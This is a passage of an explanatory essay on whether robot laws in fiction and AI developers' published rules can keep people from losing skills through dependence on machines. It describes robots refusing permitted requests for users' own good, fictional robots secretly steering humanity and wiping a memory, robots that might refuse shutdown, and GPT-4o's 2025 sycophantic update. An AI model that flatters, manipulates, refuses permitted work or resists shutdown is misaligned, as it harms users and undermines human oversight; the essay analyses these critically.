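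American scores have also fallen on some tests. In 2023, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues compared the results of about 394,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Later participants did worse on verbal reasoning, visual puzzles and sequences of letters and numbers, but better at rotating three-dimensional shapes in their heads. The participants were volunteers who found the test themselves, so the kind of person who took it may have changed. Because some scores fell while others rose, the results also don't look like a general loss of intelligence.

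Chatbots can't have caused either decline. The American data end four years before ChatGPT appeared, and the Norwegian decline began with people tested in the mid-1990s. Other technology could have contributed, since television and computer games were already common in Norway by then, and most of the Americans had access to search engines.

The Norwegian result does show that the environment can change average scores much faster than selection can. Scores there went from rising to falling among men born less than thirty years apart, about one generation in the breeder's equation. Robots that changed how children spend their days could presumably affect scores just as quickly, and a later change in schooling could raise them again.

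## Can the robot laws be rewritten to protect human effort?

Rewriting the robot laws could protect some human effort, but every version so far makes people less safe or gives them less say over what their robots do. The most direct change would be to count the loss of a skill as harm. A robot could then let people practise, but it would have to judge how much the practice was worth to them, and they might disagree with its judgment.

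### Deleting the inaction clause

The simplest amendment removes the First Law's inaction clause, leaving only "a robot may not injure a human being". Asimov tried this in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Scientists on an asteroid sometimes have to work in gamma rays, which do people no harm in short doses but destroy a robot's brain. The station's robots keep running in to save the scientists and are ruined, so the manufacturer supplies several robots without the clause.

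A robot under the shorter law may let a man keep cooking even if he burns his fingers on a pan, but it may also do nothing if he chokes on the meal. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, warns that a robot could also drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight in time. Letting go wouldn't break the law, because the robot could still prevent the injury. Once the weight was falling, the robot would have no duty to catch it, because gravity would be causing the harm.

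Better drafting would deal with the problem of the falling weight, since the law could require a robot that creates a danger to remove it. One of Asimov's later novels, in a passage Clarke quotes, has a softer version of the law, in which harm done by acting generally counts for more than harm allowed by doing nothing. Under that version, a robot would still save a choking man, but it would need a better reason to interfere with his cooking.

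Neither wording changes the Second Law. People who want to be idle could still order a robot to do everything, so the amendment protects only those who already want to make an effort.

The story also shows how hard it is to keep track of amended robots. A researcher loses his temper and tells one of them to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among 62 robots that look just like it. Calvin has to stage an emergency to find it. If some household robots had the inaction clause and others didn't, a visitor couldn't tell by looking whether a particular robot would save her.

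### The Zeroth Law

Asimov's best-known amendment to the laws adds a duty to humanity as a whole. In *Robots and Empire*, the robot Daneel works out a law that ranks above the other three and forbids robots to harm humanity or let it come to harm. A robot may then hurt one person if humanity would otherwise suffer more.

This could remedy laziness, because a robot could let individuals struggle for the sake of everyone's future. Another robot, Giskard, does so at the end of the novel. Two Spacer roboticists plan to make Earth's crust radioactive. Giskard stops the one who wants to do it within years, but lets the other do it over many decades. Giskard believes that people who have to leave Earth will recover their vigour and settle the galaxy.

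This is an appalling cure for complacency. Giskard lets Earth become uninhabitable without consulting any of its people, who outnumber those of all the Spacer worlds together. It also wipes the second roboticist's memory of the decision. Then its brain fails, because it has harmed people without being sure that humanity will benefit.

In the same novel, a human roboticist asks whether anyone can point to humanity. A doctor can see that a woman has broken her arm, but nobody can see an injury to humanity in the same way. Clarke notes that the word could mean all individual people or something distinct from them, as when people speak of "the State". A billion idle but contented people have suffered no harm as individuals, but if humanity is also a civilisation with abilities of its own, it may have suffered badly when none of them can run a power station.

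Daneel works on the problem for nearly 20,000 years. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), it tells visitors that the Zeroth Law solved the robots' problems only in theory, and that "in practice, we could never decide." It has secretly guided history all that time, partly to create a society that doesn't need robots. People in that society do their own work, unlike the Spacers, who stagnated among their servants, but they don't know that a robot is steering them.

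The secrecy follows from the laws. As Clarke explains, people would be alarmed to learn that a robot could read their minds, and alarm is a harm, so the robot may make them forget. A separate law against deceiving people would help only if it ranked above the Zeroth Law, and a robot would then have to tell the truth even when it expected the truth to be disastrous.

### Robots as partners

Roger MacBride Allen's trilogy of novels, which ends with *Utopia* (1996), changes all three laws and adds a fourth. The roboticist who designs the new robots wants them to be people's partners, not their slaves.

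| Law | Asimov's version | Allen's version |
|---|---|---|
| First | Don't injure people or let them come to harm | Don't injure people |
| Second | Obey people | Cooperate with people |
| Third | Protect yourself, unless someone orders otherwise | Protect yourself, whatever anyone orders |
| Fourth | None | Do whatever you like within the other laws |

Under Asimov's laws, a family can hand over every chore by giving orders. One of Allen's robots could refuse to cook because it wanted to do something else, and the family would have to make the meal. But the New Laws don't require robots to care whether people keep their skills. A robot that enjoyed cooking could make every meal. If it took cooperation to mean helping people get what they want, it would do all the work for an owner who didn't want to do any.

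In exchange, people give up the guarantee that a robot will rescue them or stop when they tell it to. In *Utopia*, a robot called Prospero tries to kill a man without breaking the new First Law by holding him prisoner where a comet is about to hit. If the man tries to leave, he will set off a bomb, and if he stays, the comet will kill him. This is the same loophole as in the falling weight example, because Allen's First Law also lacks the inaction clause.

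*Utopia* also gives a good reason to change the old laws. The colonists are bringing the comet down to repair their planet's ecology, and the plan puts people at risk. The robot that controls the project still has Asimov's First Law, so the colonists tell it that the project is a simulation with no real people in it. When it learns the truth, it shuts down. A society with Asimov's robots might therefore have to lie to them, or do without them, whenever it attempted something large and dangerous.

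### Complementing professionals

Other proposals address the people who build robots. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, the American law professor Pasquale asks whether Asimov's laws would allow self-driving cars, which could prevent thousands of deaths a year but put hundreds of thousands of paid drivers out of work. He instead proposes four rules for builders, the first of which is that robots and AI "should complement professionals, not replace them".

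This rule would keep people practising their work and give beginners a reason to learn it. The robot also wouldn't have to judge whether someone needs the practice each time it is given a task. But somebody has to decide which work to protect, and Pasquale calls that an open question. He thinks robot meatcutters make sense but has doubts about robot day care. In his view, machines should do dangerous or degrading work, while people keep the jobs that are, or ought to be, fulfilling. A butcher who is proud of his knife work might consider his own job fulfilling. According to *Book Reviews*, a review of Pasquale's book, his choice of laws for each field depends largely on which part of human expertise he considers most worth protecting there.

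Pasquale would give workers much of the say. In the interview *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, by Pasquale and Vaheesan, he expects teachers to stand between students and educational AI, as doctors do between patients and prescription drugs. Teachers know far more about teaching than a software company does, but they also benefit from a rule that protects them, and a student who would learn more from a machine has little say. Pasquale concedes part of this objection, saying that wanting to keep a salary is not a good argument for stopping a technology and that carriage drivers had no right to block the adoption of cars. In Futures Podcast's *New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale*, he says he expected his first rule to be controversial, partly because many people want to see the professions automated.

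The rule might also preserve a job while the worker's skill declines. The planning program at the cancer hospital complemented its dosimetrists, yet some of them said they had become slower when working without it. To protect their skills, the rule would have to specify which parts of the task people keep. The rule also applies only to professionals, so it would not stop a robot from taking over from a man who cooks for pleasure.

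### Doing without robots

The Settlers in Asimov's novels avoid robots altogether. Following their example would give people plenty of reasons to exert themselves, but it would also bring back many injuries that robots prevent. Clarke lists furnaces, deep water, outer space and radioactive places among the environments where robots can replace people, and few people would think the skill of working beside a furnace was worth the risk of burns.

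A ban would also be difficult to introduce late. People who had forgotten how to run their water supply would need years of training before they could safely switch off the machines. Under Asimov's laws, the machines might also refuse to be switched off. Clarke points out that a robot can refuse an order to destroy itself if obeying would harm a human. As people became more helpless, losing their robots would harm them more, which would give the robots stronger grounds for refusing.

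### Counting lost capability as harm

People could change what the robots count as harm rather than remove the robots. The new rule might forbid a robot to do a task for someone if that person would lose an ability, or fail to gain one, as a result. But someone would have to decide how this rule ranks against the Second Law.

Suppose the rule protecting human effort ranks above obedience. A nurse comes home from a twelve-hour shift and asks her robot to make dinner. Her cooking has been getting worse, so the robot refuses and tells her to cook for herself. She can't overrule the robot, because her order ranks lower than the rule. This is paternalism, because the robot overrides her wishes for her own good. Williamson's humanoids did the same to Underhill, though they stopped him from doing things rather than making him do them.

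The rule would be crueller to a man with failing eyesight, whose robot might refuse to read his letters to him on the grounds that he needed the practice. A sensible designer would make an exception for disability, and then presumably for illness and exhaustion, but the robot would have to judge how tired the nurse was.

If the rule protecting human effort ranks below obedience, it no longer applies once the nurse says "just make dinner". People mostly lose skills by handing over tasks willingly, so a rule that any request cancels would usually fail to protect those skills. It would still stop robots from offering help, so people would have to ask. The puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that even the slight bother of asking might preserve some practice.

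Putting the new rule inside the First Law, with the same weight as preventing physical injury, would give the robot conflicting duties to keep the nurse from burning herself and to keep her able to cook. If the two were evenly balanced, the robot might get stuck like Speedy, stepping towards the stove and back again. Clarke notes that this kind of deadlock can happen within a single law.

### What practice is worth

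A robot with the right numbers could choose between those duties by arithmetic. Suppose a task carries a 1 percent chance of an injury that would reduce a person's well-being by 100 units, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. If the practice is worth 2 units to her, the robot should stand back, because she gains 1 unit on average. If the practice is worth only 0.5 units, the robot should step in, because she would otherwise lose 0.5 units on average.

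The answer depends on estimating the risk accurately. If the true chance of injury were 3 percent, the expected harm would be 3, and the robot should step in even if the practice was worth 2. Clarke points out that most probabilities of this kind are matters of judgement, for robots as well as people. Still, a robot could improve its estimate by keeping a record of injuries.

The value of practice is harder to estimate because it differs from person to person. Suppose half the people in a town value practice at 2 and the other half value it at 0.5. The table shows how much better or worse off the townspeople are, on average, than if the robot always did the task.

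| What the robot does | People who value practice at 2 | People who value it at 0.5 | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stands back | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Suits each person | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

A robot with one policy for everybody achieves at most half of what it could if it knew its owner. But asking the owner may not be enough, because people can misjudge how much a machine's help harms them, as the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot did. The nurse may say that cooking is worth nothing to her tonight, and wish in ten years that she had kept it up. Even if the robot correctly predicts her regret, she can reply that how she spends her evening is her choice, and no measurement can settle whether her present wishes should count for more than her future ones.

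Her practice may also benefit other people. Suppose she is one of the last people in town who can repair a water pump, and an hour's practice is worth 0.5 to her and 0.8 to everyone else. The total, 1.3, exceeds the expected harm of 1, so the robot should stand back. But she would bear all the risk, and most of the benefit would go to her neighbours. A robot that let her take that risk for their sake would be applying something like the Zeroth Law to a single town.

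The robot could also go wrong by considering one session at a time. Missing one session does little harm, because a skill survives a week off. Suppose stepping in prevents expected injuries worth 1 unit per session, while each missed session seems to set the person back only 0.5. The robot would then step in every time. But after 200 missed sessions in a row the skill would be gone, a loss of 300 units. The injuries prevented would be worth only 200, leaving the person 100 units worse off. To avoid this mistake, the robot would have to judge the person's habits over several years.

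### Weighing, advance limits and rescue

A robot could weigh its aims against each other instead of ranking them, so that it would not have to either refuse every request or grant every one. The nurse's request would count without settling the matter. If practice is worth 2 and the expected harm is 1, the robot should cook whenever her request weighs more than 1. It might only chop some vegetables if she asks casually, but make dinner if she says "please, I'm exhausted".

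But weighing requires the robot to know the value of practice and to assign a weight to each request, and people would soon learn to say they were exhausted. Ties are less of a problem, because Asimov's later robots break them by choosing at random. A more awkward problem, raised by Clarke, is that when the force of each law varies with the circumstances, people have to reason carefully to work out what a robot will do. They may find it easier to leave that judgement to a robot, which would defeat the purpose of a law meant to keep them thinking.

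People could also set their own limits in advance. The nurse might tell her robot on Sunday that it may cook on workdays but not at weekends. The robot would no longer have to estimate how much she values practice, and it would be following her instructions when it refused to cook on Saturday. In "With Folded Hands", Sledge protected himself from the humanoids in much the same way.

For this to work, her Sunday order has to outrank the one she gives on Saturday, when she is hungry. One solution is to let her cancel the limit whenever she likes but have the change take effect the next day. The laws would also have to stop her brother from cancelling it for her, since Asimov's robots obey everyone equally.

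The robot would also need some common sense about exceptions. Clarke discusses the order "Do absolutely nothing until I call you!" A person would understand that a fire overrides the order, but a literal-minded robot might stand still during one. Asimov doesn't seem to have considered whether the laws still bind a waiting robot. Clarke points out that if they don't, an attacker could disable a robot security guard by telling it to wait.

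Limits on robot help that people set for themselves in advance suit adults who know what they are giving up. A five-year-old can't sensibly set her own, and someone who has never learned a skill may not know what it would be worth. Such limits also do little to protect skills that matter mainly to other people, because most people would set limits with their own lives in mind.

Treating rescue differently from routine help would deal with much of the danger. The robot would always prevent a serious injury if it could, regardless of its orders. For example, it would have to catch a falling weight no matter who had dropped it. It would do everyday tasks only within the limits the person has set.

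A robot that stood beside the stove and grabbed the pan when it tipped might prevent nine injuries out of ten. The expected harm would fall from 1 to 0.1, so cooking would be worthwhile even for someone who valued the practice at only 0.5. The robot could then let nearly everyone cook, even if it knew little about them. Driving instructors do something similar when they let a learner drive but keep a second brake pedal on their own side.

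People who trust the robot to catch the pan may watch the pan less carefully, though, just as the students seem to have searched circuit boards less carefully when they had a reliable robot partner. They would also get no practice in emergencies, which Bainbridge's plant operators most needed to be able to handle. Someone must decide what counts as a rescue. Catching a tipping pan clearly does, but paying an overdue tax bill that could cost the nurse her house is harder to classify.

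A robot could combine these approaches. Rescue would remove most of the danger, and limits set in advance would remove most of the guessing. The robot would have to weigh aims only for people who couldn't or didn't set limits, and for skills that a whole society needs. In those cases, it would still sometimes have to overrule someone.

### Adding laws and replacing old ones

Clarke tried to write down all the laws that Asimov's robots seem to follow, and ended up with seven. One forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions, and another forbids it to help build robots that the laws don't bind. Going from three laws to seven raises the number of pairs that can conflict from three to 21, and an eighth law, about capability, would raise it to 28. Ranking the laws determines which one takes priority in each conflict, but it doesn't make the result sensible. Clarke expects that extra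 laws would make the existing problems worse and create new ones. He also thinks that writing such laws for real robots would be a political process, and would probably produce generalities too vague for any engineer to program.

Changing a robot's laws may also not be enough to change its values. Clarke argues that most of those values would be implicit and have effects throughout the system, so engineers couldn't simply replace one part with another. If a household robot were built to save people trouble, for example, that aim might affect how quickly it picks up a dropped spoon, whether it finishes a child's sentences and how it arranges the kitchen shelves. A new law about practice would leave those habits in place until someone noticed them. Clarke also judges, from about fifty years of software maintenance, that changing an existing program to do something new is at least ten times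 as hard as building a new one to do it.

The manufacturer could replace the robots instead, but old models would remain in use for years. In Asimov's stories, it leases its robots and takes them back within 25 years. If it replaced the same number every year, 80 percent would still have the old laws after five years and 60 percent after ten. People whose new robots refused to help could also ask a neighbour's old one.

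The old robots might even resist the change. If a new law let people take more risks, a robot with the old First Law could see the new law as a danger to them. Clarke worries, on a larger scale, that people in a future culture might care about different things from the people who built their robots, and might struggle to win back the right to change the values they had inherited.

### Asimov's wording and the problems of any rules

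Some of these failures come from the way Asimov wrote his laws, and better wording would fix them. The First Law doesn't account for the benefits of taking a risk or distinguish a small burn from a death. The Second Law gives a stranger's order the same force as the owner's. Clarke also mentions a character in *The Naked Sun* who accuses roboticists of leaving key words out of the First Law, which in practice covers only harm that a robot knows about. In the novel, one robot can put poison in a glass of milk and another can serve it without either knowing that they are killing someone.

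Other problems would affect any rules about helping people. A robot has to predict what will happen if it stands back, and it may be wrong. It has to compare an injury with a lost ability, with no agreed unit for measuring both. Two people may want different things from it, and one person may want different things on different days. Clarke thinks many of the weaknesses he found are likely to appear in any robotic code of conduct. *Robot Ethics*, a 2007 editorial, goes further and suggests that all attempts to govern complex robots with coded rules may be misguided.

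That conclusion is too strong if it rests only on the rules being imperfect. Parents and teachers face the same problems. They have no formula for when to help a child with her homework, and they often get it wrong, but most children learn to read anyway. A robot with imperfect rules might do about as well as an average teacher. But its mistakes would be harder to correct. A teacher who helps too much affects one class, which will probably have a different teacher next year, while a badly written law would affect every home with the same kind of robot.

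Clarke suggests treating the laws as guidelines for designers instead of building them into the machine. He also recommends designing systems so that people have to keep using their own expertise. For example, a program that plans radiation treatment could prompt the dosimetrist for a rough plan before showing its own. The program wouldn't have to determine whether she needed the practice, because every user would get some. The hospital would have to accept that each plan took a little longer.

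## What do AI developers' rules say about dependence, and do they work?

Anthropic tells its model Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest, and OpenAI wants its models to help people make their own decisions. But both companies expect a model to do the task for someone who simply wants it done. Nobody has shown that these rules preserve people's skills, and both companies admit that their models don't always follow them.

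### How written rules reach a model

Anthropic and OpenAI write long documents in ordinary English about how their models should behave, then train the models to follow them. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic uses its document to generate example conversations and rank possible responses, then trains the model on this material. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' responses.

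A model that has learned from many examples of patient tutoring will usually tutor patiently, but it may still give away the answer when a student words a question unusually. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, as a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems.

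Anthropic generally prefers explaining its reasons to imposing strict rules. Strict rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they go wrong in situations their writers didn't foresee. Training a model on a narrow rule can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions, which might teach a model to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person. A rule that people must attempt a problem before getting help could also backfire if it taught the model to avoid helping people.

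### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in someone's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and then Claude should just provide it. That changes if the user has said he wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for him. Claude should give emotional support to someone who turns to it for help, but also show that it cares whether she has other people to turn to.

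Much of the document supports doing what the user asks. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. It says unhelpfulness has real downsides and calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful. Claude is supposed to weigh these considerations against the user's long-term flourishing, but Anthropic gives no formula for doing so.

This approach easily handles a programmer who needs an unfamiliar library for one afternoon, or a student who mentions an exam on Friday. A junior developer who asks for code every day and never mentions learning is harder, because in any single conversation he looks like the first programmer. To treat him differently, Claude would have to notice the pattern over months and then guess whether he would mind relying on Claude this much.

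His own reflection might not settle the matter either, because he may not know what he is losing by relying on the help. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so they could have sincerely endorsed their reliance on it.

### OpenAI's emphasis on intent and agency

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means understanding what people want instead of following their instructions literally.

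Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision adds principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. OpenAI says the five values were already in earlier versions. In February 2025, for example, it wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions".

Making your own decisions is different from keeping your skills. In an example that Infobae describes, someone asks for help comparing job offers. The model may consider priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. She still chooses the job, but she gets little practice at comparing offers.

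*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a test much like Anthropic's. If the model expects that a person might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check with them. Anthropic applies this idea directly to reliance and learning, while OpenAI applies it to requests in general. The result is presumably the same for a user who simply wants working code, because writing the code does what they intend.

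thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict. The junior developer would make a better example. Giving him the code respects his intent, and asking whether he wants to learn might support his agency, but asking every day would be annoying.

Both companies let the businesses that build products on their models set stricter rules. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024, it gave the example of an app whose developer tells the model to tutor a 9th-grade student with hints and not to reveal the solution. The developer's instructions take precedence over the student's, so she can't get the answer just by asking. A school could therefore rank protecting students' effort above obeying them, the ranking that led to trouble between the nurse and her robot. Adults who use an ordinary chatbot at home have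 no school to set such a rule for them.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it agree with people too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It names emotional over-reliance as one of the company's safety concerns. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

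The Model Spec already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that its changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The training therefore encouraged sycophancy even though the written rule hadn't changed.

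Nobody measured whether any users lost a skill because of the update, so it is only indirect evidence about dependence. But the same kind of training could encourage dependence if people give a thumbs-up to finished answers more often than to hints. Users noticed the flattery quickly because they could see it in a single reply. Dependence would be harder to catch, because a student who receives a complete and correct solution has no reason to complain.

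Eighteen months later, OpenAI was still trying to reduce flattery. On the day it published the revised Model Spec, it also updated GPT-6 to make its responses less flattering for signed-out ChatGPT users and those on the Free and Go plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### Alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, call the underlying problem "alignment myopia". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. To do this, developers often ask people to rate responses or choose which of two they prefer, then train the model to produce responses that score well. These judgments reflect what people like now, which Denton and colleagues argue may differ from what will benefit those people later.

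A simplified calculation shows how much training can amplify such a preference. Suppose people prefer a full answer to a hint 80 percent of the time. In a common method, the answer then earns a reward that is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Training multiplies the odds that the model gives the answer by

e^(1.4/β)

where β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model started by giving answers and hints equally often, it would end up giving answers 80 percent of the time with β at 1, and 94 percent of the time with β at 0.5. One person in five preferred the hint, but in the second case only about one response in 17 would be a hint.

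Training on written principles reduces reliance on ratings. But Denton and colleagues point out that it still mostly involves judging responses one at a time, and each response can be reasonable even when their combined effect over a year is not. The robot that judged each missed practice session separately had the same problem.

They also draw a lesson from the systems that recommend videos and posts. Early versions aimed for clicks and likes. When companies realised that these could conflict with users' longer-term interests, many switched to measures such as how long people kept using the service. Continued use would be a poor measure of how much an AI benefits its users, because someone who can no longer work without the AI will keep using it.

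The paper is an argument and contains no new experiment. Its evidence on lost skills includes the short experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin. Those experiments don't show that training AI models on user ratings has already made anyone permanently less capable.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that the real danger is people handing over their judgement without deciding what to keep for themselves, rather than losing a skill. They suggest AI systems should give reasons, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. This would help a person evaluate an answer, but she would get less practice than if she had worked it out herself.

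### Tests of what models do

Researchers have begun to check whether models follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that significant gaps remain between the rules and models' behavior, and gives GPT-4o's sycophancy as an example. OpenAI published its own tests for the Model Spec in March 2026. But a model could pass all of these tests while its users lost skills, because the rules allow it to write code for the junior developer every day.

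HumanAgencyBench, which academic researchers released in 2025, is more directly about dependence. It scores models' replies to simulated users on six kinds of behaviour, including whether they encourage learning and leave important decisions to the user. The researchers found that models gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. Because the users were simulated, the benchmark doesn't measure whether people would learn more from a model that scored well.

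Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders rarely see but also a stake in the result. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's view of reality or lead her to act against her own values, such as one in which she asks Claude to write an emotional message to her partner and sends it word for word.

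Severe cases were rare but more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm. This supports the argument about alignment myopia, since a developer who trained a model on those ratings might make such conversations more common. However, the researchers could see only what people typed, so they usually couldn't tell what happened afterwards. They also didn't test whether anyone had become worse at writing or making decisions.

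### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, proposed a different way to design AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. It might learn, for example, that somebody likes doing a task himself.

Suppose the man who loves cooking gets a new robot that doesn't know this about him. The robot estimates a 60 percent chance that he wants it to make dinner, which would be worth 2 units to him, and a 40 percent chance that he would rather cook, in which case taking over would leave him 4 units worse off. Making dinner without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 on average. Asking annoys him slightly, which subtracts 0.1, but the robot then cooks only if he wants it to. The robot should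 ask, because asking is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 on average.

The more confident the robot is, the less it gains by asking. Once it thinks the chance that the person would rather cook is below 2.5 percent, the expected loss from a mistake is less than 0.1, and it should stop asking. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" behave as if they had always been certain, so Underhill can't change their minds by telling them he wants door knobs.

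Learning from behaviour can also mislead the robot. If the man lets it cook on forty evenings when he is tired, it may infer that he doesn't like cooking. By then he may be out of practice and prefer the robot's dinners, so its guess would have become correct partly because of its own help. Satisfying his preferences would then mean cooking every night. Russell worried that people would become dependent on machines, and he thought the remedy would have to be cultural. People would need to value being able to do things for themselves.

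### Keeping people's options open

Some researchers try to help people without guessing what they want. They give the machine the goal of increasing a person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions can affect what happens:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the person's action, S is the resulting state of the world, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much you learn about the result from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. If each action always leads to the same result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. A woman who can walk into any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. If a robot locks four of the rooms, she has 2 bits, and if only one room is left, she has none.

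In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues tested this idea in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment". In simple simulated worlds, they compared an empowerment assistant with assistants that tried to infer a person's goal. The empowerment assistant avoided some of the others' failures when the goal was ambiguous or they had guessed it wrong. It also helped volunteers control a simulated spacecraft.

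The volunteers did better while the assistant was helping, but this assisted performance doesn't show what they could do alone. The formula has the same limitation. It gives a high empowerment score to someone whose robot carries out any order, because she can bring about almost anything by speaking, even if she has forgotten how to do it herself.

A designer could instead calculate what a person can do with the robot switched off. Suppose she can achieve 64 different results with its help and only four without it, which gives her 6 bits of empowerment with the robot and 2 bits without. A robot whose goal was to raise her empowerment without it would have a reason to teach her. But it would need to predict how practice would change her abilities, which is much harder than counting unlocked rooms.

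Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. This saves an expert tedious typing, but a beginner may need to practise writing those parts.

### Competition and missing measurements

A developer whose model gave fewer answers might lose users to a competitor, probably starting with those who most wanted answers. Suppose 100 students use an assistant that gives only hints, and 60 of them want answers while 40 want hints. If 50 of the 60 switch to another product, the policy changes the habits of only the ten who stay. Anthropic says it doesn't want to serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, but it also describes commercial success as central to its mission.

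Developers would know more about this trade-off if they measured what their users could do without AI. Denton and colleagues explain that such evidence is scarce because long-term studies are hard to run on a large scale, and because the effects of AI use are hard to separate from those of other changes in a person's life. The results also usually arrive too late to influence how developers train a model.

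A model may be retired before a study lasting several years can measure its effects. According to Releasebot, OpenAI announced in its release notes between March and October 2026 that it was retiring GPT-5.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT. Researchers would have to follow people through a series of models, and couldn't easily tell which one had affected them.

A shorter trial would avoid some of these problems. A developer could ask for volunteers, randomly give half of them hints by default for three months, and then test everyone without AI. This would show whether changing the model's behaviour affected what people could do, though not the effects of a lifetime's use.

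### When holding back does harm

A model that withholds help can harm people who need it, like the man with failing eyesight whose robot wouldn't read his letters to him. A woman with dyslexia may ask an AI to correct her spelling, and someone with painful hands may ask it to write a whole email from three words. Both would be using the AI more as an aid, like glasses, than as a way to avoid practice.

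Requests usually don't include any of this information. Asking for it would make disabled people disclose medical information to get help that others receive without explaining themselves. Inferences from earlier conversations would sometimes be wrong. Giving help by default avoids both problems, but people who would benefit from doing the work themselves also get help.

Denton and colleagues accept that training for long-term well-being raises the problem of paternalism, because people and cultures disagree about what a good life involves. They want developers to state whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period and according to which values, rather than replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for everyone. Users could then at least see the choice a company had made for them, although disclosure wouldn't settle what the company should choose.

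### Optional learning modes

An optional learning mode avoids much of this conflict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each introduced one in 2025. Someone who turns it on gets questions and hints, much as the Turkish students did from their guided tutor, while everyone else can still get a direct answer. Turning it on also shows that the person wants to learn, which the model would otherwise have to infer.

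But people have to choose learning mode, and many may not. In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, most people who had an assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. People who don't realise that getting answers is holding them back have no reason to change. A student who starts in learning mode can also leave it when a problem gets difficult, which may be when the effort would teach her most.

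A school can keep the mode on in its own app, and an adult could ask for a setting that takes a day to switch off, like the nurse's limits on her robot. But the students and the adult could still open a different chatbot.
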